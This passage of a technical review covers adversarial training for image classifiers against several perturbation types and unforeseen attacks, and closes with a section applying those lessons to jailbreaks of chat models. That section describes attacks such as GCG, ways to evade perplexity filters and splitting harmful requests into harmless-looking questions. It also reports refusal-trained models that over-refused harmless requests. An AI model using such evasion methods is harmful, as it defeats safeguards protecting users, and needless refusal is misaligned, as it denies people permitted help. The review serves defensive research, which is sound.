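Its advantage in robustness also varied between research groups. The table shows union robustness on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ noise. Budgets and networks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Tested by | "Max" rule | "Avg" rule | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
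| Maini and colleagues | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 39.7% | 34.1% | 42.7% |
| Croce and Hein | 44.0% | 40.1% | 43.9% |

Maini and colleagues' lead over the avg rule was 6.4 points in their own paper and 8.6 and 3.8 points in two replications. Their lead over the max rule was 12 points, but only 3 and 0 in the replications. They found the max rule ahead of the avg rule only on MNIST, and took this as a sign that both rules are unpredictable across datasets. The other two groups found the max rule ahead on CIFAR-10 too, so the difference in ranking may owe more to tuning than to the dataset. To get their best CIFAR-10 models from either rule, Maini and colleagues had to train with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 used in testing.

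Tuning adds to the compute a defender needs, because failed runs use compute too. On MNIST, few settings had worked for the max rule, but around 40% of those tried for multi steepest descent gave a union robustness above 50%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) still used multi steepest descent as a baseline. Its method, which routes each image to specialised parts of a network, raised union robustness from the baseline's 15.21% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

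### Sampling one type per batch

A simpler way to save compute is to draw one perturbation type at random for each batch and run only that attack. Each update then takes about the same compute however many types are on the defender's list. With this method, Madaan and colleagues cut training time on CIFAR-10 to 5.5 hours, from 16.3 with the max rule. Union robustness fell from 39.7% to 35.0%, which was still slightly better than the avg rule's result after 16.9 hours of training.

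Uniform sampling lost accuracy mostly on the hardest type, $\ell_\infty$ noise, where it reached 35.1%, compared with 39.9% for the max rule. Under $\ell_1$ noise, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.8%. Unlike the max rule, uniform sampling uses as many updates on the easy types as on the hard ones.

Madaan and colleagues recovered most of the loss with two additions. One is a penalty for giving different predictions on the original image, the attacked image and a noisy copy. The other is a small network that learns which noise to put into that copy. With both, union robustness reached 41.4% after 8.4 hours, which is 1.3 points lower than multi steepest descent reached in twice the time.

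Sampling has a disadvantage that grows with the list, because each type gets only $1/n$ of the updates. With 21 types, a given attack comes up once in 21 batches on average. Random draws can also pick the same attack several times in a row and damage robustness to the others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* estimates how far the parameters can safely move. Let $R$ be the average loss over the attacks and $\Delta\theta$ the change in parameters from training on one of them. The change in $R$ is then at most about

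$$-\lVert\nabla R\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi + \tfrac12\lambda\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2.$$

The angle $\psi$ lies between the gradient of the average loss and the gradient for the chosen attack, and $\lambda$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. The gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the possible harm grows with its square. The average loss will therefore not rise as long as

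$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\lVert\nabla R\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda}.$$

When two attacks conflict more, the angle is wider and the safe distance is shorter. The paper replaces uniform sampling of attacks with a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. The algorithm picks an attack more often if its recent use in training reduced the loss on that attack and on others, but it still returns to rarely used attacks. The paper claims better overall robustness than earlier sampling methods with little computation.

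### Training on the extreme norms only

Croce and Hein found that defenders could drop one of the three noise types from training. Classifiers trained only on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, the two extremes, were also robust to $\ell_2$ noise.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose its pixel weights are $w_i$ and it classifies an image correctly with a margin $m$, so an attacker has to lower the score by $m$ to change the answer. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves every value and lowers the score by $\epsilon_\infty\sum|w_i|$. An $\ell_1$ attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, which lowers the score by $\epsilon_1\max|w_i|$. If both attacks fail, then

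$$\sum|w_i| < \frac{m}{\epsilon_\infty} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max|w_i| < \frac{m}{\epsilon_1}.$$

An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers the score by $\epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight times the sum of all the weights (ignoring signs), so

$$\epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum w_i^2} \;\le\; \epsilon_2\sqrt{\max|w_i|\,\sum|w_i|} \;<\; \frac{\epsilon_2\, m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}}.$$

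Every $\ell_2$ attack with a budget up to $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ therefore fails too. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are $\epsilon_\infty = 8/255$ and $\epsilon_1 = 12$. These give a limit of about 0.61, which is above the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

This assumes that the boundary between two classes is flat. A flat boundary that avoids all the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also avoids everything between them. A curved boundary could pass through the gaps, so robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations would guarantee robustness only to $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.22 or less.

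Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Croce and Hein tested which limit described them better. They trained models with different pairs of budgets, chosen so that the flat-boundary limit stayed at about 0.62 while the curved-boundary guarantee ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The models' robustness to $\ell_2$ noise was similar throughout, as the flat-boundary argument predicts. They also found that the max rule almost never selected the $\ell_2$ attack during training, even though that attack took up roughly a third of the rule's attack computation.

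The method runs one attack per batch, either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$, and more often chooses the attack with the higher recent error rate. The table compares it with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, using the same network and a single GPU.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Union robustness after full training |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ noise only | 151 | 6.3% |
| Extreme norms, one per batch | 160 | 42.4% |
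| All three norms, one per batch | 161 | 40.4% |
| Multi steepest descent | 306 | 43.9% |
| "Max" rule | 466 | 44.0% |
| "Avg" rule | 479 | 40.1% |

Extreme-norm training took about a third as long as the max rule and lost 1.6 points of union robustness. The resulting model was never trained on $\ell_2$ noise, but its accuracy under that noise was 66.4%, compared with 68.7% for a model trained only on $\ell_2$.

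Starting from an existing specialist saves much more compute. Croce and Hein took an $\ell_\infty$ specialist with 7.7% union robustness and trained it on the extreme norms for three epochs, which took about eight minutes. Union robustness rose to 42.2%. Training the same kind of network from scratch with the max rule takes 80 epochs, or more than ten hours. On ImageNet, a single epoch of 13.5 hours raised union robustness from 0% to 21.7%.

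The specialist loses some of its original robustness in the process. Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise fell from 48.1% to 44.3% in the small CIFAR-10 network, and from 65.6% to 54.3% in the largest one. The shortcut also requires an already trained specialist, because short fine-tuning of an ordinary, non-robust network gave much worse results.

### Perturbations without a shared geometry

The extreme-norm shortcut depends on a known relation between the three noise types, in which $\ell_2$ noise lies between the other two. Rotations, colour shifts and weather effects have no such relation to one another or to noise. The flat-boundary argument fails even among rotations, because averaging a picture with its rotated copy pixel by pixel gives the two images overlaid, not a picture rotated half as far. A classifier that resists attack on both the original and the rotated copy therefore may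 not resist the rotations in between.

Croce and Hein also tested their models on simulated fog and snow, with the attacker choosing the most damaging pattern. Extreme-norm training raised accuracy under snow from 3.9% to 33.4% but lowered accuracy under fog from 47.3% to 34.8%. The defender could not have predicted from the geometry of the noise budgets which of the two to add to training.

Other researchers had reduced the compute needed to train against a single perturbation type by merging the steps of the PGD attack with the model's updates. Tramèr and Boneh saw no clear way to extend this to a union of types that includes rotations, since the attacker doesn't find rotations with PGD. They also suspected that a fast search over a union might be hard when the sets of allowed changes barely overlap.

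Sampling still works, because it only requires an attack for each type. When Madaan and colleagues added spatial attacks to their sampled noise types, accuracy under spatial attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.4% to 68.9%, and training took no longer. However, the defender has to know the attack and include it among the sampled types.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, also used fine-tuning against attacks other than noise, including warping and colour changes. They trained a model on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs whenever a new type appeared. If four types appear one after another, retraining from scratch with the max rule each time takes about as much compute as $100 + 200 + 300 + 400 = 1{,}000$ epochs of single-type training, while fine-tuning on one type per batch takes $100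 + 3 \times 10 = 130$.

Plain fine-tuning on a new attack reduces robustness to earlier ones, so Dai and colleagues added a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's output scores. They had proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves those scores, plus an error term that shrinks as the sample of images grows. The proof doesn't assume any relationship between the changes each attack is allowed to make, so it also covers pairs such as noise and colour shifts. In tests with $\ell_2$ noise, warping and colour changes, the penalty raised union robustness by 5.48 points and added little training time. However, the bound is useful only when both attacks move the scores slightly, and training can enforce that only for attacks the defender already has.

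## Image attacks left out of training, 2019 to 2026

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for testing image classifiers on attacks left out of their training. Four of the six attacks in an early version were new, and the other two were $\ell_1$ noise and elastic warping.

- JPEG changes the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores a picture, so each change spreads over a small block of pixels.
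- Fog lays simulated fog over the picture, and the attacker chooses its pattern.
- Snow covers small areas with flakes, whose brightness and direction the attacker chooses.
- Gabor adds a texture of short stripes.

The attacker uses gradients to find the most damaging fog or snow. Random weather hardly affected the classifiers, but faint snowflakes chosen by the attacker did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

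Raw accuracies would be hard to compare across these attacks, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. The benchmark therefore compares each classifier with specialists. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the classifier's accuracy under attack $A$, and ATA is the best accuracy that any model trained against $A$ reached at that strength. For elastic warping, the six ATA values fall from 85.9% to 22.5% and add up to about 402, so a classifier whose six accuracies add up to 201 would score 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

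Testing at six strengths avoids the misleading results that a single strength can give. For example, one classifier trained on $\ell_2$ noise seemed to resist weak elastic warping but failed when the warping was strong.

### Transfer from noise training to other attacks

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, with noise budgets on the 0 to 255 colour scale. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2,400 is enough to change every colour value in the image by about 6 steps.

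| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score under $\ell_\infty$ | Score under $\ell_2$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
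| Both, 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| Both, 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Training on $\ell_2$ noise raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against every held-out attack except fog, including elastic warping, snow and Gabor stripes, which look nothing like $\ell_2$ noise. Some robustness therefore transfers to attacks the defender never used. But 50.7 is still well below what specialists achieve, since the best score against each attack was above 80 and often above 90.

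Stronger $\ell_\infty$ training helped only up to a point. Raising the noise limit from 4 to 16 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5. A developer who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ noise would have chosen the model that was worse on average against other attacks. Kang and colleagues concluded that heavy $\ell_\infty$ training fits the model too closely to that type of noise.

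Training on both noise types took twice the compute and added only 0.2 points to the best mUAR. Other combinations reduced robustness. For example, at the largest budgets tested, a model trained on $\ell_1$ noise scored 59 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while one trained on both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise scored 44. Adding an attack to training therefore did not reliably improve robustness to that attack or to others.

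Some methods raised mUAR without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a classifier on random mixtures of simple edits to each picture, raised the mUAR of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 95.1%, whereas heavy $\ell_2$ training had reduced it by about 10 points. Training another network on roughly a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

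AugMix raised the score from 24.9 to 38.8 under elastic warping and from 11.9 to 24.7 under snow, but left it at 1.8 under the JPEG attack. AugMix would add no protection against an attacker who can choose the method, because they would use JPEG.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Another option is to train on a set of changes wide enough to include attacks nobody has thought of. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against every change too small for a person to notice. They approximated human perception with a measure called LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations:

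$$d(x_1,x_2) = \lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Perceptual adversarial training then uses the ordinary min-max objective with $d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon$ as the set of allowed changes.

To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one original and one attacked, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Attacks that people found equally noticeable had similar LPIPS distances, even when their noise measures were very different. One moderate LPIPS budget can therefore cover warping, recolouring and noise, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ budget large enough to include warping would be too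 large to train on.

The inner attack is harder to run than PGD for noise because a neural network now defines the boundary of the allowed set. Instead of projecting back after every step, the attacker maximizes

$$L(\tilde x) - \lambda\max\bigl(0,\; d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\bigr),$$

which subtracts a penalty once the image leaves the perceptual budget. The full attack tries several values of $\lambda$. Training uses a faster version that skips this search and sometimes goes over the budget.

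On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the method with training directly on the four test attacks.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each attack | n/a | 49.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 65.0% | n/a |
| One attack per batch | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| "Avg" rule | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
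| "Max" rule | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Both perceptual models had higher union robustness than the max rule, although they had trained on none of the four attacks and took a quarter of the time to train. The AlexNet version beat the warping and recolouring specialists on their own attacks. However, its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise was about 20 points below the $\ell_\infty$ specialist's, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 23 points below a normally trained model's 94.8%. The version that measures distance with the classifier's own activations was only about 12 points below the normally trained model on unaltered images.

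Drawing one attack per batch had worked well for noise types but almost completely failed here. Warping appeared in about a quarter of the training batches, yet the model's accuracy under warping was only 1.2%.

On 100 classes of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy against the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training and 0.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training. Perceptual training had 72.6% accuracy on unaltered images, down from 89.1% with normal training.

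Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to $\ell_2$ noise or warping was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. The test attacks therefore lay largely inside the set the model had trained on, even though their methods were new to it. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) objected to calling such attacks "unforeseen" and reserved the term for attackers who can go beyond the training set. On that definition, perceptual training works mostly by widening the set of attacks the model is trained on. A visible sticker on a road sign is still outside the perceptual set, because people notice it even though they read the sign correctly.

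The model also remained weak against the perceptual changes it was trained to resist. Under the full perceptual attack, accuracy was 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 model had trained with twice the perceptual budget used in this test, so a small training budget cannot explain its low accuracy. The faster attack used in training probably missed many of the adversarial images that the full attack finds.

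### Penalising variation under known attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked what a defender can learn about an unknown attack from a weaker, known one. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and final layers that turn features into a label. Suppose the defender trains on a set of changes $S$ and the attacker uses a larger set $T$ that contains it. Their measure of variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

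$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

They proved that the extra loss from the larger set has a limit,

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\sigma$ is the most the final layers can magnify a difference in features and $\rho$ is the most the loss can magnify a difference in the output. The argument is short. Take the worst image in $T$ and the worst image in $S$. Both belong to $T$, so their features differ by at most the largest distance within $T$. The final layers and the loss can then magnify that difference by at most $\rho\sigma$.

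The defender does not know $T$ and so can't measure $V(h,T)$, but can measure variation under the known attack, $S$. This helps if low variation on $S$ guarantees low variation on $T$. The guarantee holds when the feature extractor is linear and $T$ is the same noise as $S$ with a larger budget, because doubling the budget doubles the variation. It fails when there is no training attack, because $S$ then contains only the original image and the variation on $S$ is always zero. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for neural networks when $S$ and $T$ are different kinds of attack, such as noise and warping.

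Variation regularisation adds the measurable part to the training objective:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y) + \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2.$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second term makes the model give similar outputs for any two versions of a picture that the known attack can produce, whether or not either causes an error.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. In the fourth column, the attacker can use either the noise used in training or warping. In the last column, the attacker can also use recolouring and larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise.

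| Training | No attack | Trained noise | Trained noise or warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $\ell_2$ with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty considerably improved robustness to warping without reducing robustness to the noise used in training. The union figures also rose by about 10 points or more, but they are still low. For comparison, a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture is right 10% of the time under any attack, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The $\ell_\infty$ model lost another 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

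The penalty worked better when combined with perceptual training. With a small perceptual budget of 0.5, it raised union robustness on the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' test from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Both results were better than those of the max rule, which reached 21.4% and 84.0% after training on all four attacks directly. However, accuracy under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise fell by about 7 points. With the larger budget of 1, the penalty raised union robustness by only one point, but it raised accuracy under the full perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

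To test whether the theory applied to real networks, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation in 315 saved models for each of two training attacks. Variation under the larger set grew at most linearly, with a fairly small slope. This supports the assumption for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise, the only types tested. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss under a new attack.

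### Average and worst-case scores over 180 attacks

Each of these defences was tested on its own set of attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on the same 180 attacks, covering nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types were three kinds of noise, two JPEG attacks, two kinds of warping, recolouring and the perceptual attack. None of the models had been trained on all nine types.

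For each attack $P$, the benchmark divides a model's accuracy by that of specialists trained on the same attack at the same strength. It then takes either the average or the lowest of these ratios:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}.$$

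The specialists, which supply $\mathrm{acc}^{*}$, all use a fairly small network called ResNet-18. A larger network could in principle score above 100.

The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The 3.30 is a percentage of a specialist's accuracy under the same attack, so if the specialist kept 60% accuracy, the defended model kept about 2%. Since no specialist can exceed 100%, the model's accuracy was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

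Part of the gap comes from the range of attack strengths. The weakest $\ell_\infty$ attack changes each colour value by about 1 step out of 255 and the strongest by about 25, while the usual training limit is 8. Many of the attacks in the average are weaker than those used in training, and the minimum can come from one much stronger than any used in training. Still, the same kind of network can do better against each attack when it is trained against that attack alone, as the specialists were.

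Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The best average score across the 20 strengths was 38.48 for elastic warping and 50.35 for the other kind, which moves pixels more individually. Different models achieved these two scores, and neither model was among the top three overall.

Different models had the best average and the best worst-case scores. A model trained on three noise types with Madaan and colleagues' method and a model trained on $\ell_2$ noise combined high average scores with high accuracy on unaltered images. Both had used extra training data. The top three worst-case scores belonged to perceptual training, perceptual training with the variation penalty, and a method that penalises sensitivity to random changes. These three ranked fourth to sixth on average and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of all 16 models. The methods meant to cover unknown attacks therefore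 improved worst-case scores, but their models still failed almost completely in the worst case.

Dai and colleagues then trained their own models, varying one factor at a time, with perceptual, $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks in training.

A million extra synthetic images raised the average score for all three kinds of training. The worst-case score stayed about the same for perceptual and $\ell_\infty$ training and fell for $\ell_2$ training. The extra data helped the perceptually trained models mainly against attacks they already resisted fairly well, such as noise and JPEG attacks, and made them less robust to recolouring and one kind of warping.

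The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the deeper ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although earlier work had found that larger networks do better against the noise used in training. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks fit the training attacks more closely. After perceptual training, however, larger networks tended to do better against recolouring and one kind of warping.

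Longer training raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score. An untrained network is effectively guessing, so its accuracy is about 10% under any attack. As it learns to classify, it starts to rely on features that some attack can change, and accuracy under that attack can fall below 10%. With $\ell_\infty$ training, most of the fall came in the first 50 passes through the data.

Dai and colleagues trained on the worst attack, elastic warping, using the max rule to combine it with the perceptual attack. The results changed little over the course of training. Leaving elastic warping out therefore doesn't fully explain the failure on it. Specialists did learn to resist it, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning to resist it and the other attacks together.

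### Eighteen new attacks and later work

In a later version of their paper, Kang and colleagues added eighteen new attacks and changed the score. The new benchmark uses eight core attacks on the full ImageNet dataset. Four are revised versions of JPEG, elastic warping, snow and Gabor. The other four overlay wood-like rings (Wood) or coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), shift colour channels in horizontal bands (Glitch), or make parts of the picture coarser (Pixel). The main score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength. UA2 can't be compared with mUAR because it isn't measured relative to specialists.

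The table shows how much that average can hide.

| Classifier | No attack | UA2 | Highest single accuracy | Lowest single accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% (Wood) | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% (Wood) | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% (JPEG) | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
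| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 39.1% (Elastic) | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, $\ell_\infty$ limit 4 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% (JPEG) | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 27.7% | 46.2% (Kaleidoscope) | 14.2% (Snow) |

As before, $\ell_2$ training transferred to some very different attacks. Compared with normal training, it raised accuracy from 0.1% to 15.4% under Snow and from 0.4% to 12.2% under Glitch. Kang and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as a stronger baseline than $\ell_\infty$ training, but its whole advantage in this table comes from the JPEG attack, under which the $\ell_2$ model kept 39.7% accuracy and the $\ell_\infty$ model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the $\ell_2$ model averaged 10.2% and the $\ell_\infty$ model 10.4%. The $\ell_2$ model probably did better under JPEG because converting an image to JPEG frequencies roughly preserves straight-line distance,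 so a JPEG attack is close to $\ell_2$ noise.

DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, had the best result despite having no adversarial training. It was also the only one of these six models to keep more than 10% accuracy under every core attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another modern network, had no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ noise but a higher UA2 than the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. UA2 also rose with size in this family of networks, from 9.8% at 29 million parameters to 19.1% at 198 million. This differs from the pattern in *MultiRobustBench*, where the networks were smaller and all trained on attacks. Larger networks may therefore do worse only when they are trained on a narrow set of attacks.

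Combining adversarial training with random image edits also worked better than either alone. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, $\ell_\infty$ training with a limit of 4 gave a UA2 of 37.3%, and the augmentation method PixMix gave 15.0%. Combining them gave 45.1%, along with higher accuracy on unaltered images than $\ell_\infty$ training alone.

Kang and colleagues also retested the defences meant for unknown attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. The best noise-trained model scored 22.6%, perceptual training 26.2%, and perceptual training with the variation penalty 29.5%. Both methods still helped against attacks their inventors had not chosen, but by less. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own test, perceptual training beat $\ell_2$ training by about 15 points in average accuracy against unseen attacks, but here it beat the best noise-trained model by only 3.6. This fits the objection that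 Laidlaw and colleagues' test attacks lay mostly inside the perceptual set.

Kang and colleagues report a much larger gain from training on several noise types. They say that Madaan and colleagues' method raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best noise-trained baseline. But the same paper lists a model of the same architecture, trained only on $\ell_2$ noise, at 45.8%. The gain over that model is about 5 points, and a model trained on a single noise type with a great deal of generated data also reaches 51.1%.

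Work from 2025 and 2026 still relied on attacks the defender already had. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* lengthened the list of training attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues fine-tuned on each new attack after it appeared, and the 2026 paper *Robust CurveMoE* dealt with the union of noise types.

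## What the image record predicts for jailbreak training

Most new image defences failed when other researchers re-tested them, often with existing attacks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that research on chat models could repeat this pattern. Other researchers who had worked on adversarial images tested which of the old results carried over to chat models.

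### Text searches that missed known solutions

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two automated text searches, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model whose training discouraged toxic answers. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA, the better search, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna but reached 61% against a chat model without safety training, so the safety training seemed to work.

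To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They took a short text that GPT-2, a small older model, almost always continues in the same way, such as "Barack". They then tried up to a million token sequences in front of it and chose the rarest next word that appeared as the target, so brute force had already found at least one solution to every problem. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

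The failure of these searches was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. In models that also accept images, PGD on the pixels of an attached image produced the toxic text every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too, and GCG did so later in 2023. Yet *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, cited their paper as evidence that safety-trained models counter a wide range of text attacks. The survey also discussed jailbreaks, but its account of the paper omitted the finding that the attacks were too weak to show whether the models were robust.

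### Why adversarial training looked too expensive

GCG was strong enough to test chat models but too slow to use in training them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that GCG took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. A single gradient computation can fool an image classifier, and even strong adversarial training uses fewer than ten attack steps per update. Finding one GCG string took thousands of model evaluations and sometimes hours on several processors.

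Jain and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful prompts that people had already written to provoke bad answers. These prompts made up about a fifth of the training examples. The GCG attack succeeded on 96% of harmful requests without this training and on 95% to 96% with it.

The models had hardly learned to refuse at all, so this result isn't good evidence that refusal training fails to transfer from one jailbreak family to another. They still answered 89% to 94% of harmful requests that came without any attack, compared with 95% for the model trained normally. More forceful training made the models useless. Training only on harmful prompts soon produced a model that refused harmless requests as well. When the researchers also trained the model away from the harmful answers in the data, it repeated "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions.

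The objection about compute applied only to searches over text. A month later, Schwinn and colleagues reported a continuous attack that made Llama-2-7B-chat, another open model, begin a compliant answer to every harmful request in a standard set. The attack needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

Jain and colleagues also argued that the image precedent could mislead. Image researchers had learned to distrust filters that detect attacks, because an attacker can usually search for inputs that both evade the filter and fool the classifier. For chat models, they tested a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught every GCG suffix. When they added fluency to the attack's objective, the search could not produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective, and its success rate fell to about that of the plain request. The filter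 also flagged roughly one in ten ordinary prompts.

They left open whether better text searches would remove this advantage. But an attacker doesn't need a better search to evade a perplexity filter, because a persuasion attack is fluent prose and gives the filter nothing unusual to detect. Jain and colleagues similarly noted that an attacker can get around adversarial training by choosing a different perturbation type or, for text, a different search method.

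### Whether jailbreaks are harder or easier than adversarial images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than image problems. They use case studies and report no new experiments.

An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so researchers can agree on a limit, such as changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble any original, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was. Researchers therefore let the attacker use any text, and they have no agreed set of attacks for comparing defences.

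Strong attacks are also harder to find automatically for language models than for image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers found more damaging inputs than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find chat model jailbreaks that automated searches miss. A defender who trains on automatically generated attacks may therefore never train on the most effective ones.

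Measurement is also less reliable for jailbreaks. Many language models that judge answers count anything that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar judge can also get a near-perfect score despite missing harmful answers, because the judge misses them too.

Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view, which they attribute only to "some researchers". On this view, an image classifier has to get every class right, whereas a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. A model that learned to avoid them would resist jailbreak families it was not trained on. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so each answer can look acceptable on its own. Their reply shows that the goal is hard to define, but not how often training on some families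 protects against others.

### Five predictions and their tests

The image results lead to five predictions about training against jailbreaks. In the table, "joint model" means a language model trained on several jailbreak families.

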